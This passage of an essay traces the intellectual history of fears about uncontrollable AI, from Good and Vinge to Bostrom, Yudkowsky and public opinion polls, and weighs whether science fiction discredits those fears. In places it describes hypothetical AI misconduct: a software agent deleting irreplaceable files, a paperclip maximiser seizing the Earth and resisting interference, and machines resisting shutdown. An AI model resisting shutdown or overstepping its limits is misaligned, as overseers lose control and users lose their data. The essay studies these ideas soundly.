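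The influence of Vinge's fiction is easy to document, but it does not always concern uncontrollable AI. Kelly (2010) reports in *Singular Visionary* that many internet veterans cite *True Names* as a formative influence on their ideas about internet policy, and the issues he mentions are privacy, anonymity and multiple identities.

### A First Law for software

A year after Vinge's paper, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, took Asimov's Laws as the starting point for ordinary engineering work. *The First Law of Robotics* describes a software agent whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90%, which it does by deleting irreplaceable files. The program is neither intelligent nor hostile, and it does harm by following its instruction literally.

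Their remedy was to give the agent two kinds of standing instruction. Under the first, "dont-disturb", a condition that holds for a file at the start must still hold after every step of the plan, even if that prevents the agent from carrying out the user's order. The second, "restore", lets the agent break the condition while it works, but the agent must put things right by the end unless the user's order requires otherwise.

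A dont-disturb condition might require every file to be either on backup tape or still on the disk. Before the agent adds "delete this paper" to its plan, it checks whether the deletion would break the condition. If the paper has no backup, the agent must back it up first, free the disk space another way, or, if it can do neither, refuse the order. The check is fast, which was a main reason for using it, since proving in general that an action is harmless would take an agent far too long.

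The method protects only what somebody has thought to list, which was also the problem with the rules for scoring Wiener's war games. It also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about its world and that nothing else changes while it acts. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged these limits. They were especially wary of the part of Asimov's First Law that forbids allowing harm through inaction, because an agent that followed it strictly might spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent instead of doing useful work.

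Weld and Etzioni's "The First Law of Robotics" draws on fiction more clearly than any other work of the decade. Its title comes from Asimov's law, its first sentence credits him, and its reference list includes his 1942 story *Runaround* but nothing by Wiener, Good or Vinge. The paper also made technical progress on literal obedience by turning a worry into a definition that a program could check. Weld and Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody could make them safe, but they weren't worried about extinction.

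### The Extropians, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The Extropians' mailing list, which started in 1991, is the most important gap in the record. *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits it with many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later developed in public. Muehlhauser thought the list was private until 1998, but a commenter found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the archive, and he conceded that he probably had the wrong year. That still leaves about five years in which somebody may have stated an idea first without leaving a public trace. Members discussed Vinge's singularity, so the list at least brought his argument to younger readers.

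Nick Bostrom was one of them. In his 1997 paper *Predictions from Philosophy?*, subtitled "How philosophers could make themselves useful", he included the future of intelligent machines among the subjects philosophers could work on. His 1998 paper *How Long before Superintelligence?* argued that machines would surpass people within the first third of the twenty-first century, relying partly on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. The 1998 paper also gave a definition of superintelligence that people still use, but its subject was timing, and neither paper added a new element to the fear of uncontrollable AI.

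Bostrom's more distinctive work came just afterwards. *The Misfit Prodigy* says he was studying "existential risks" by 2001, a category that put machine intelligence beside other threats to humanity's whole future. He then devised the paperclip maximiser, a machine that improves itself to raise a paperclip factory's output. In the version *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes, it turns the Earth and everyone on it into a factory and has a reason to stop anyone who might interfere. Wiener's automatic bottle factory of 1960 is the same example without the self-improvement or the resistance. Bostrom may have thought of the factory example independently, since it is an obvious choice for anyone thinking about machines that do too much of what they were built for.

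Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that he came across the idea of the singularity at about sixteen, in a collection of Vinge's stories. His essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) begins with computers whose speed doubles every two years. Once the computers do the research, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, so an endless series of doublings, including the first two-year one, fits into four years. The argument adds a timetable to Good's intelligence explosion and assumes that the research gets no harder.

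In these early texts, Yudkowsky wanted an intelligence explosion to happen as soon as possible. He later explained that he had expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to work out what was right and do it. The Singularity Institute, which he helped found in 2000, set out to build advanced AI because of the good it might do.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was more cautious. He now expected the first AI able to rewrite itself to have at least the potential for "nearly absolute physical power over our world", and asked how its makers could ensure that it used that power well. He rejected fixed laws like Asimov's, which treat the machine as an opponent to restrain. He argued that the AI should want to be benevolent and should keep improving its idea of what that means. Good had said in 1958 that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. Yudkowsky's contribution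 was to treat this as a design problem and spend hundreds of pages on it. He has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

### Joy's essay

Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought these ideas to a general audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which *Wired* published in April 2000. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because each might produce things that copy themselves. He proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work, a much milder demand than Butler's in 1863.

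Joy dated his alarm to a conversation in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines. In Kurzweil's new book, Joy read a passage predicting that people would drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. He then found that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology, had written the passage. Joy also drew on Moravec's account of robots displacing humans. He remembered reading Asimov's *I, Robot* when he was young, but he didn't say that it had frightened him.

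Joy added little to the five parts, since Butler had made the argument about dependence 137 years earlier. Joy's position and audience mattered more, because he was the chief scientist of a large computer company writing in a popular magazine.

### New ideas and new institutions

The new ideas of the 1990s were mostly refinements, such as Vinge's argument about confinement and Weld and Etzioni's formal constraints. Organised work on the problem was newer, although Good had asked for it in 1970. In 1998 Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted using technology to enhance people. The Singularity Institute followed in 2000 and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. For the first time, some people were employed to think about the problem and had colleagues who would read their work.

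Writers on AI risk had little standing. In 2003, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe". *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, recalls that around 2007 most people still associated AI risk with "random Internet crackpots".

Self-improvement is the idea whose passage through this period is most clearly documented. Vinge quoted Good, and Yudkowsky named Vinge. Bostrom quoted Good's paragraph too and called Vinge's essay "seminal", though he avoided the word "singularity" because of its utopian associations. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes his 2014 book as a response to ideas he had met two decades earlier, when he became a transhumanist. Readers who learned about superintelligence from Bostrom or Yudkowsky therefore learned ideas that go back, through the 1990s, to a statistician's 1958 lecture.

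Current work on the off switch owes more to the institutions than to any text of the decade. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012, and its researcher Nate Soares and his colleagues studied how to design a machine that accepts being shut down. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* summarises their finding that a machine that values shutdown too little will resist it, while one that values it too much will try to make people press the button. A machine that is exactly indifferent may take large risks and force a shutdown unless they turn out very well.

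By then, the fears of takeover and literal obedience had several sources, only some of which came from the 1990s. The fear of opacity has the weakest connection to the period's best-known writers. Yudkowsky's early designs were for an AI that would understand and rewrite its own code, which is nearly the opposite of a network that nobody can read. Researchers who worked with neural networks in the 1990s did face the problem. In 1995, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle published a survey of methods for extracting readable rules from trained networks, a practical need for people who wanted to know why a network had given a particular answer.

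## How far stories and films shaped opinion

Few people outside computing ever read Good or Vinge, so the fear must have reached the public some other way. People were reading about thinking machines in newspapers in 1946, 38 years before *The Terminator*, though film is usually suggested as the way the fear spread.

### The electronic brain in the newspapers

In February 1946 the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer built for it at the University of Pennsylvania. A mathematician pushed a button, and the machine added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds, less than the 30 seconds the shell would have taken to reach its target. In a press release, the War Department (1946) described a machine "expected to revolutionize the mathematics of engineering". Newspapers called it a "magic brain", a "wonder brain" and a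 "mechanical Einstein".

The computer scientist Dianne Martin analysed this coverage in *ENIAC* (1995), which adapted her 1993 study of the "awesome thinking machine". She looked mainly at the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. The articles repeatedly described computers as fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. She argued that this coverage shaped how the public saw computers for decades.

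Martin's evidence for the coverage is good, though the cuttings come from the papers of two computer inventors, who may not have kept a typical selection. Her evidence for its effect is much weaker. She notes that people in later surveys agreed with statements resembling the old headlines, but she did not compare people who had read such articles with people who hadn't. The headlines are also poor evidence of fear. She reproduces about three dozen, and none warns that people might lose control of the machine. One article called ENIAC a "mathematical Frankenstein", but as a compliment, because it calculated quickly and made no mistakes.

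Oxford University Press's essay on Turing quotes newspapers of the late 1940s and early 1950s that predicted "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and people would become "degenerate serfs". When engineers displayed a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". These quotations show that newspapers printed fears of a machine takeover, but the essay gives no count of how often they did.

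Reporters could get this material from eminent people without turning to science fiction. In October 1946 Lord Mountbatten said in a speech reported around the world that engineers were designing machines to exercise "choice and judgement". Douglas Hartree wrote to The Times that "electronic brain" was a misleading term. Turing also tried to calm the public at this stage. According to Martin, he told a reporter that the fashion for belittling human reason "leads straight to Nazism". In The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), mathematicians and computer scientists worried about robots "going insane" or helping dictators to rule the world, while the men who built the machines expected them to create jobs.

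Norbert Wiener was the most prominent of these scientists. Freethink's article about him reproduces a newspaper headline, "Machines That Think Held Evil". According to the article, reporters presented him as a better-educated Samuel Butler. In 1960 another newspaper reported IBM's reply under the headline that electronic brains posed no threat of taking over. The cuttings come from Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about technology to cast doubt on new ones, so the selection may exaggerate how alarmed the press was. But the cuttings show that Wiener's argument reached ordinary newspaper readers without the help of a film.

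Computer companies evidently thought the public was uneasy. Penn State's account of research by the scholar Yood describes a public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, against the image of the mechanical brain. However, the 1950s cartoons it cites are about office workers replaced by a computer, a different worry from losing control.

### What Americans thought in 1963

The best early evidence of what people believed comes from Robert Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM. In May 1963, interviewers questioned a cross-section of 3,000 Americans. Lee published a less technical account, *The Computer's Public Image*, in the December 1966 issue of Datamation, a computer industry magazine, and the technical results in 1970.

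Lee found two sets of attitudes that were independent of each other, so knowing how strongly someone held one told him little about the other. In the dominant view, the computer was a beneficial tool for business, science and the space programme. The second view was an "undercurrent of uneasiness" about a machine that thinks for itself. Martin lists five of the statements he used to measure it:

- Computers "can think like a human being thinks".
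- They "sort of make you feel that machines can be smarter than people".
- There is "no limit to what these machines can do".
- Electronic brain machines are "kind of strange and frightening".
- They are so amazing that they "stagger your imagination".

A person could agree with all five without expecting machines to take over. Lee's account of what bothered people is closer to Turing's remark about being humbled as a species. He wrote that the idea of a thinking machine made people feel inferior, and he compared the shock to those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. But he also described an unhealthy awe of the machine as all-powerful, incomprehensible and "independent of man's will", which is similar to the fears that machines will take over and that people won't understand them.

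Lee's analysis suggested that people were uneasy mainly about the idea of "some sort of science-fiction machine" that could do human thinking. He expected readers to assume that people mainly feared for their jobs. The quoted phrase is Lee's own description of the machine people had in mind, so it does not prove that science fiction caused the unease. When he discussed where people's knowledge came from, he named newspaper stories and television events such as election broadcasts. He did not report asking whether they read science fiction.

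People who knew more about computers were less uneasy. Among college-educated people without technical training, those who had indirect contact with computers through work or friends worried less than those who didn't. Familiarity may have eased their worry, or people who found computers disturbing may have avoided jobs that involved them. The Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), a Canadian survey of 1,030 people, also linked familiarity with acceptance.

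In 1971 a national survey for Time magazine and AFIPS, a federation of computing societies, found that 54% of adults thought computers dehumanised society. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976), conducted for a computing magazine, found that 37% of adults agreed with a similar statement. The drop may reflect who answered, because people who fill in a computing magazine's questionnaire probably like computers more than most. In the early 1980s, Morrison repeated Lee's questions with university students in Australia. Noble and O'Connor, in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, report that he found negative attitudes now formed the strongest pattern in the answers, including fears about jobs, reliability and the power of computers over people's lives.

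Noble and O'Connor's own survey is useful because it took place six months before *The Terminator* opened. In April 1984, they collected 271 usable responses from people at the same Australian university's library. On average, respondents leaned towards disagreeing that computers "have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter". They were much readier to agree that computers could serve evil purposes in the wrong hands. The sample is poor for measuring distrust, because people had to answer on a computer terminal, and those who disliked computers could walk past it.

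These surveys show that unease about thinking machines was well established before 1984. They can't show how much *The Terminator* added, because that would require asking similar people the same question before and after the film.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

Newspapers provide a longer record. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three online workers to read each one and mark the hopes and concerns it expressed. They then calculated the share of each year's AI articles that contained each concern.

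The share of articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Discussion of AI as a whole also rose sharply from 2009. Still, the newspaper published two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones over the whole period.

The finding about control rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. To avoid missing any, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. They also used Skynet and *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film about a robot that escapes its maker, as examples in defining loss of control, which may have encouraged workers to look for film plots. None of this is likely to produce a threefold rise by itself, but the rise's exact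 size is uncertain.

The timing doesn't clearly support the idea that films shaped opinion. The link between AI and the newspaper's subject keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, around the time of *Terminator 2*, but concern about control became much more common only in later years. However, the share of AI articles that discussed AI in fiction grew over the thirty years. The articles that Fast and Horvitz quote as examples of the concern are about real people: a group of computer scientists debating limits on research in 2009, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking's worries in 2015. Because the full record starts two years after *The Terminator*, it can't show what the newspaper's coverage was like before the film.

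To partly check whether the public shared the concern, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to recognise it and ran the program on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. The trend was similar to the newspaper's, which suggests that the concern was not limited to its editors.

According to *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sanguinetti and Palomo examined how news outlets convey "AI anxiety" by presenting AI as autonomous, opaque and outside human control. They found more coverage, and more negative coverage, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with regional media driving the increase. This is a correlation in time, but the likeliest trigger here is a product that people could try for themselves.

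### What people have heard and what they fear

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on portrayals of AI, based on work with Cambridge researchers. It argued that fiction focuses too much on humanlike machines and on extreme hopes and fears, and that this could distort public debate and regulation. The argument is reasonable as a description of the stories, but the report did not measure their effect on readers and viewers.

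Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, who worked on the same project, came closer in a 2019 survey of 1,078 people in Britain. They described eight common stories about the future of AI, four hopeful and four fearful, and asked people whether they had heard each one and how they felt about it. Stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. People were more excited than concerned about only two of the eight, the ideas that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life. When asked what AI was, a quarter of respondents thought it meant robots.

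The quarter who answered "robots" may have been influenced by films, since robots are far more prominent in films than in the software most people use. But factories also have robots, and newspapers often illustrate articles about AI with pictures of robots. We also can't tell where someone heard a story just because they know it.

Polls show that worry about AI has grown recently. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in 2025. The increase came in the months after ChatGPT's release, when no film about AI had a comparable reach. Monmouth University asked whether machines that think for themselves might one day threaten humanity's existence, a question closer to the fear of uncontrollable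 AI. The share who were worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in early 2023.

In a 2025 YouGov poll, 43% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. The wording differs from Monmouth's, so the lower figure does not show that worry fell. Both questions also measure fear of uncontrollable AI only indirectly, because a respondent may expect people to cause a catastrophe by using AI as a weapon.

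In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner offers an argument, rather than a finding, about why people mention *The Terminator* so often. People judge an unfamiliar problem by whatever example comes to mind most easily, he argues, and history has few examples of a new technology threatening everyone. So they turn to films instead, and experts do the same.

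Drezner also thinks that the choice of fictional example affects how an audience interprets the danger. If so, a film could shape the fear without having started it. Someone who pictures Skynet may expect a sudden attack by a hostile machine and pay less attention to Good's machine, which stays in charge by giving useful advice.

### Experiments with arguments and scenarios

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in a 2018 study that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is a correlation, and as in any study that doesn't assign viewers at random, people who already fear machines may simply enjoy films about them. The finding also concerns weapons rather than AI in general.

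Recent experiments on AI risk have mostly used non-fiction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that avoided the subject of extinction. Aschenbrenner's piece, a vivid scenario set in the near future, is the closest to a story. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a similar method with the public and gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks. Both designs can separate the effect of reading from people's existing opinions, but neither tests a novel or a film.

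Arguments can apparently change people's minds about AI risk in one evening. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched 89 people's survey answers from before and after a discussion at Harvard of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it.

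This was not a randomised experiment. The audience chose to come, nobody surveyed a similar group that stayed at home, and people may give the answer a speaker has just spent an evening defending. Soares was also studying the effect of his own book. Even so, the difference between newcomers and experts suggests that a first encounter with the argument matters most.

*The As-If Machine*, an October 2026 paper on a different subject, is consistent with this. It describes an AI system that helps people imagine how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. The simulations changed attitudes, and the closer a risk came to feel, the more attitudes changed. This link was about 50% stronger for attitudes to satellites than for attitudes to science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. One possible reason is that people already had firmer views on science funding.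 The simulations were tested experimentally, but the comparison between the two subjects is weaker evidence because they differ in many other ways.

If vivid scenarios matter most where opinions are unsettled, *The Terminator* may have influenced viewers more in 1984 than it would today. This is plausible but hard to test, because most people now know the story.

### What researchers say changed their minds

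In their own accounts, AI researchers describe fiction as a real but limited influence. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed AI researchers in Britain about what they read for pleasure and how it affected their work. Some said fiction had influenced their choice of career or their thinking about ethics. These interviews can show how stories matter to particular people, but not how common such influence is. A book that draws someone into AI may also do so by making intelligent machines attractive rather than frightening.

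Among people known for worrying about AI, Yudkowsky is the clearest example of someone influenced by a science fiction writer. But the idea he found in Vinge's stories first made him eager for superintelligence, and he came to fear it later. Bill Joy traced his alarm to Kurzweil, not to Asimov.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI systems possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but said he changed his mind after seeing what large language models could do and comparing them with brains. Thousands of copies of a model can learn separately and share everything they learn, which people can't do. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, also pointed to the abilities of ChatGPT and its successors. Neither man named a film as his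 reason. Both had presumably known about films like *The Terminator* for decades without becoming alarmed, so such films poorly explain why they changed their minds in 2023.

Other prominent people worried about AI have used films to introduce the subject. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, began a newspaper article by mentioning *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas about a scientist whose mind is put into a computer. They warned readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. A month later Elon Musk mentioned *The Terminator* in a television interview about the dangers of AI, and that August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Anyone relying on the interview alone would probably overestimate the film's influence on him.

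People can also be wrong about their own reasons, or leave out the embarrassing ones. A scientist who wants others to take a warning seriously has a motive to cite evidence rather than a film. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about AI as a threat to human existence. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly over cause and effect and what will happen next. Koçak and her colleagues caution that the reasons people state may not be the ones that produced their opinions. This also applies to Hinton and Bengio, although a sudden change of mind is easier to date than a lifelong attitude, and so easier to check against events.

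### Two presidents and two films

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. At a White House meeting the following week, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey looked into it and told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

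This is a strong case of a film influencing an official. The question, the inquiry and the directive came in that order, and the directive is a public document, though the account of the meetings depends on people's memories. But Reagan asked about the teenager who gets into the computer, and the directive dealt with intruders and spies. It did not address the film's other danger, a machine that keeps playing after everyone wants it to stop.

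The film's writers had also consulted Willis Ware, a computer security expert at the RAND Corporation who had been warning about such break-ins since the 1960s. Officials had largely ignored him. His warning reached the president through the film, much as Good's ideas about artificial brains had reached readers through Clarke's novel.

The case that a film influenced Joe Biden is weaker, although the film is closer to the subject. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) is about an AI that has escaped human control, and Biden also watched it at Camp David. When he signed an executive order on AI that October, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

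Reed's remark is second-hand, and he did not say that the film caused the order. He also described how Biden reacted to fake images of himself and to software that can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. The White House had already published principles for the use of AI in October 2022 and called in the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film opened. At most, the film may have made Biden more interested in work his staff had already begun.

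## Whether a fictional origin counts against the fear

In January 2026, Jensen Huang complained on a podcast that well-respected people had spread an "end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative" about AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. He said he appreciated that most people grew up enjoying science fiction, "but it's not helpful". In a July interview, he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense".

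Huang didn't explain why it should matter that a fear sounds like science fiction. Written out in full, the argument would be:

1. The fear of uncontrollable AI comes from science fiction.
2. Beliefs that come from science fiction do not track the truth, because writers choose plots that entertain people, not plots that are likely.
3. The fear therefore deserves little weight.

Few people state all of this, but several have come close. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, had pointed out that AI had not spiralled into uncontrollable dominance "out of a science-fiction movie". The movie comparison may be the magazine's and not his. Adam Becker, who wrote the 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, says more bluntly in Singularity Weblog's *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths* that "Silicon Valley has confused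 science fiction with science".

Dejan Grba gives the most careful version of the argument that a fictional origin counts against the fear. He thinks science fiction has inspired several generations of engineers and can make certain ideas seem established whether or not they are valid. He writes that fictional AI can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not "valid foresights or technology assessments", because it is drama made for popular consumption.

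Grba also argues against Bostrom directly, saying there is no reason to believe that software built to pursue a fixed goal would come up with the idea of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. He does find it plausible that engineers may irreversibly entrust critical tasks to powerful systems that lack common sense. This is close to what Wiener warned about in 1960, so even a severe critic of science fiction's influence accepts part of the fear.

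### Other suspects

The premise that the fear comes from fiction is true of some parts of it and of some people who hold it, such as anyone who worries about AI only because of *Terminator 2*. Judging by his own account, Geoffrey Hinton did not get his worry from a film.

Some critics make a similar argument but trace the fear to a different source. Ball blames the AI industry in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article in Prospect magazine. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate by "capitalising on a long cultural history of narratives" about intelligent machines, which had made people receptive to the fear.

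Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and calls human-level AI itself a "sociotechnical fiction", meaning something imagined within science and technology that people do not recognise as fiction because it has scientific authority behind it. If he is right, the fact that Good published his argument in a technical volume does little to support the fear. However, his description covers scenarios, prototypes and technical documents for any technology that does not exist yet, and would have included the plans for the first moon landing. Calling something a sociotechnical fiction therefore doesn't settle whether anyone will build it.

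Hopes for AI have fictional sources too. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted a 2025 episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, to the influence of science fiction on people who promote AI. Becker's complaint also covers Mars colonies and "posthuman utopias". If a fictional origin discredits the fear, it should also discredit much of the enthusiasm, which Huang would presumably not accept.

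### What a belief's source can and can't show

The genetic fallacy is judging whether a belief is true by its source alone. Someone could learn from the invented murders in Agatha Christie's novels that strychnine kills people, and they would be right. Christie had worked in a hospital dispensary and knew about poisons. Asking a toxicologist is a better way to check the claim than asking her readers where they got the idea.

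A better version of the argument is what philosophers call debunking. If people would hold a belief whether or not it were true, their holding it is no evidence for it. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right on some days, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. Fear of AI might be similarly uninformative. Studios would make films about murderous computers even if real computers were never going to hurt anyone, because heroes need opponents.

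Suppose Anna thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and then learns that half the public is worried.

- If the public would be just as worried in a world where AI was safe, she has learned nothing, and her estimate should stay at 5%.
- If people are twice as likely to worry when the danger is real, her odds go from 1 to 19 up to 2 to 19, and her estimate should rise to about 9.5%.

Debunking is therefore a good objection to citing opinion polls as evidence that AI is dangerous. It doesn't give Anna a reason to go below 5%, because a fear's origin in fiction isn't evidence that the fear is wrong. It also doesn't affect reasons she can check for herself, such as Wiener's argument that people react too slowly to correct a fast machine whose workings they don't follow. She can assess that argument without knowing which stories influenced him.

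The same test applies to reassurance. Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on, so he would have a motive to call the danger nonsense whether or not it was. He in turn suggests that some AI companies, which are his customers, hope for regulations "to their advantage". Both suspicions may be fair, but neither gives Anna any evidence about how machines will behave.

### Szilard and the atomic bomb

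In 1932 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" that destroy most of the world's great cities. Szilard later recalled that the book impressed him but that he regarded it only as fiction.

The following September, in London, Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". This annoyed him, and he kept thinking about it. He realised that if an atom could absorb one neutron and release two, those two could set off two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. Eighty doublings turn one neutron into about a million billion billion. He applied for patents on the chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He explained that he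 knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

In 1934, a critic could have dismissed Szilard's fear of atomic bombs because it came from science fiction, which doesn't track the truth. The critic would have been fairly accurate about the fear's origin, since Szilard got his picture of the consequences from Wells's novel. But the conclusion that the fear deserved little weight was badly wrong, as the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed in 1945.

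This is partly because Wells drew on existing science. He dedicated the novel to a book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had explained how much energy radioactive atoms contain. Wells was right about the energy and that armies would use it in weapons, but he was wrong about how the weapons would work, since his bombs keep exploding for weeks.

Szilard also changed his mind when the evidence changed, so his belief did not depend only on what he had read. By December 1938 his search for a suitable element had failed, and he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no point in keeping the patent. Within weeks he heard that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he asked the Admiralty to disregard his letter. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn found at Columbia University that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons. If they had found none, he would probably have given up on the idea again.

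Still, people remember this case because Wells turned out to be right. He also wrote about Martian invaders and an invisible man, and preparing for either would have been wasted effort. The example shows that the dismissive argument can lead from a true premise to a false conclusion, but not that science fiction is good at forecasting. Szilard also had an advantage that people worried about superintelligence lack, because he could test the crucial step in a laboratory years before anyone built a bomb.

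### Generalising from fiction

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in a 2007 essay against generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating invented events as if they were past cases to learn from. An author picks one plot out of an enormous number of possible ones, and rarely because it is likely. Someone who has watched Skynet launch its missiles therefore has no more data about AI than before. Yudkowsky thought that films do harm even as a starting point for discussion, because people adjust too little from what the film showed them.

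*The Terminator* is not evidence about real AI, whether viewers find it frightening or reassuring. In the films, some people survive the machines' attack and fight back with reasonable success. skluug, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that "there would be no movie if humans didn't stand a chance". A viewer who expects a fair fight with a superintelligent machine has picked up that idea from films that included one because the story required it. Someone who dismisses a warning about AI because it reminds them of Arnold Schwarzenegger is also relying on fiction, since a film's silliness is not evidence about computers either.

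skluug also challenges the premise that such stories are unconnected with the truth. People find them believable, on this view, for the same two reasons that make the danger believable: machines may one day be more powerful than people, and they may not share people's goals. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the plot is arbitrary. It isn't enough to make the stories evidence, because audiences will also accept ghosts. But it does direct attention to two claims that people can argue about without mentioning a film.

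*Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), written when LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist, argues that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, partly agrees, saying in Hilden's article that real AI systems have "no malevolence".

LeCun's argument is the right kind of objection because it is about machines rather than who told stories about them. It works well against the fear of a machine that wants power for its own sake, but less well against the fear of one that resists being switched off only because it has a job to finish. As skluug notes, even Skynet acts to protect itself rather than out of hatred.

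A film can also draw attention to a danger that scientists already know is real. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects on course to hit the Earth. Ord thinks they helped win political support for asteroid preparedness, a few years after people had watched a comet crash into Jupiter. Astronomers were right to look for asteroids, even though *Armageddon* is a very silly film.

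### The arguments that philosophers examined

The dismissive argument is common in interviews but hard to find in academic work. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, noticed that newspapers often carry criticism of the fear while scholars rarely develop it rigorously. They chose the three arguments they considered most popular and rewrote each as premises and a conclusion. None of the three is about science fiction:

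- The Distraction Argument holds that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now.
- The Argument from Human Frailty puts the danger down to human weakness, much as Samuel did when he said that people were blaming the computer for human failings.
- The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument holds that people would have chances to step in before a catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues found the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms unconvincing where it relies on causal claims. The argument assumes that such talk increases hype and investment, but they found no evidence that it caused the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They suggest that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry. More money could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Academics, politicians and campaigners,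 as well as technology executives, signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk, which counts against the premise that executives dominate the discussion.

One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, so a reader might suspect bias. That is a good reason to check their reasoning rather than skip it.

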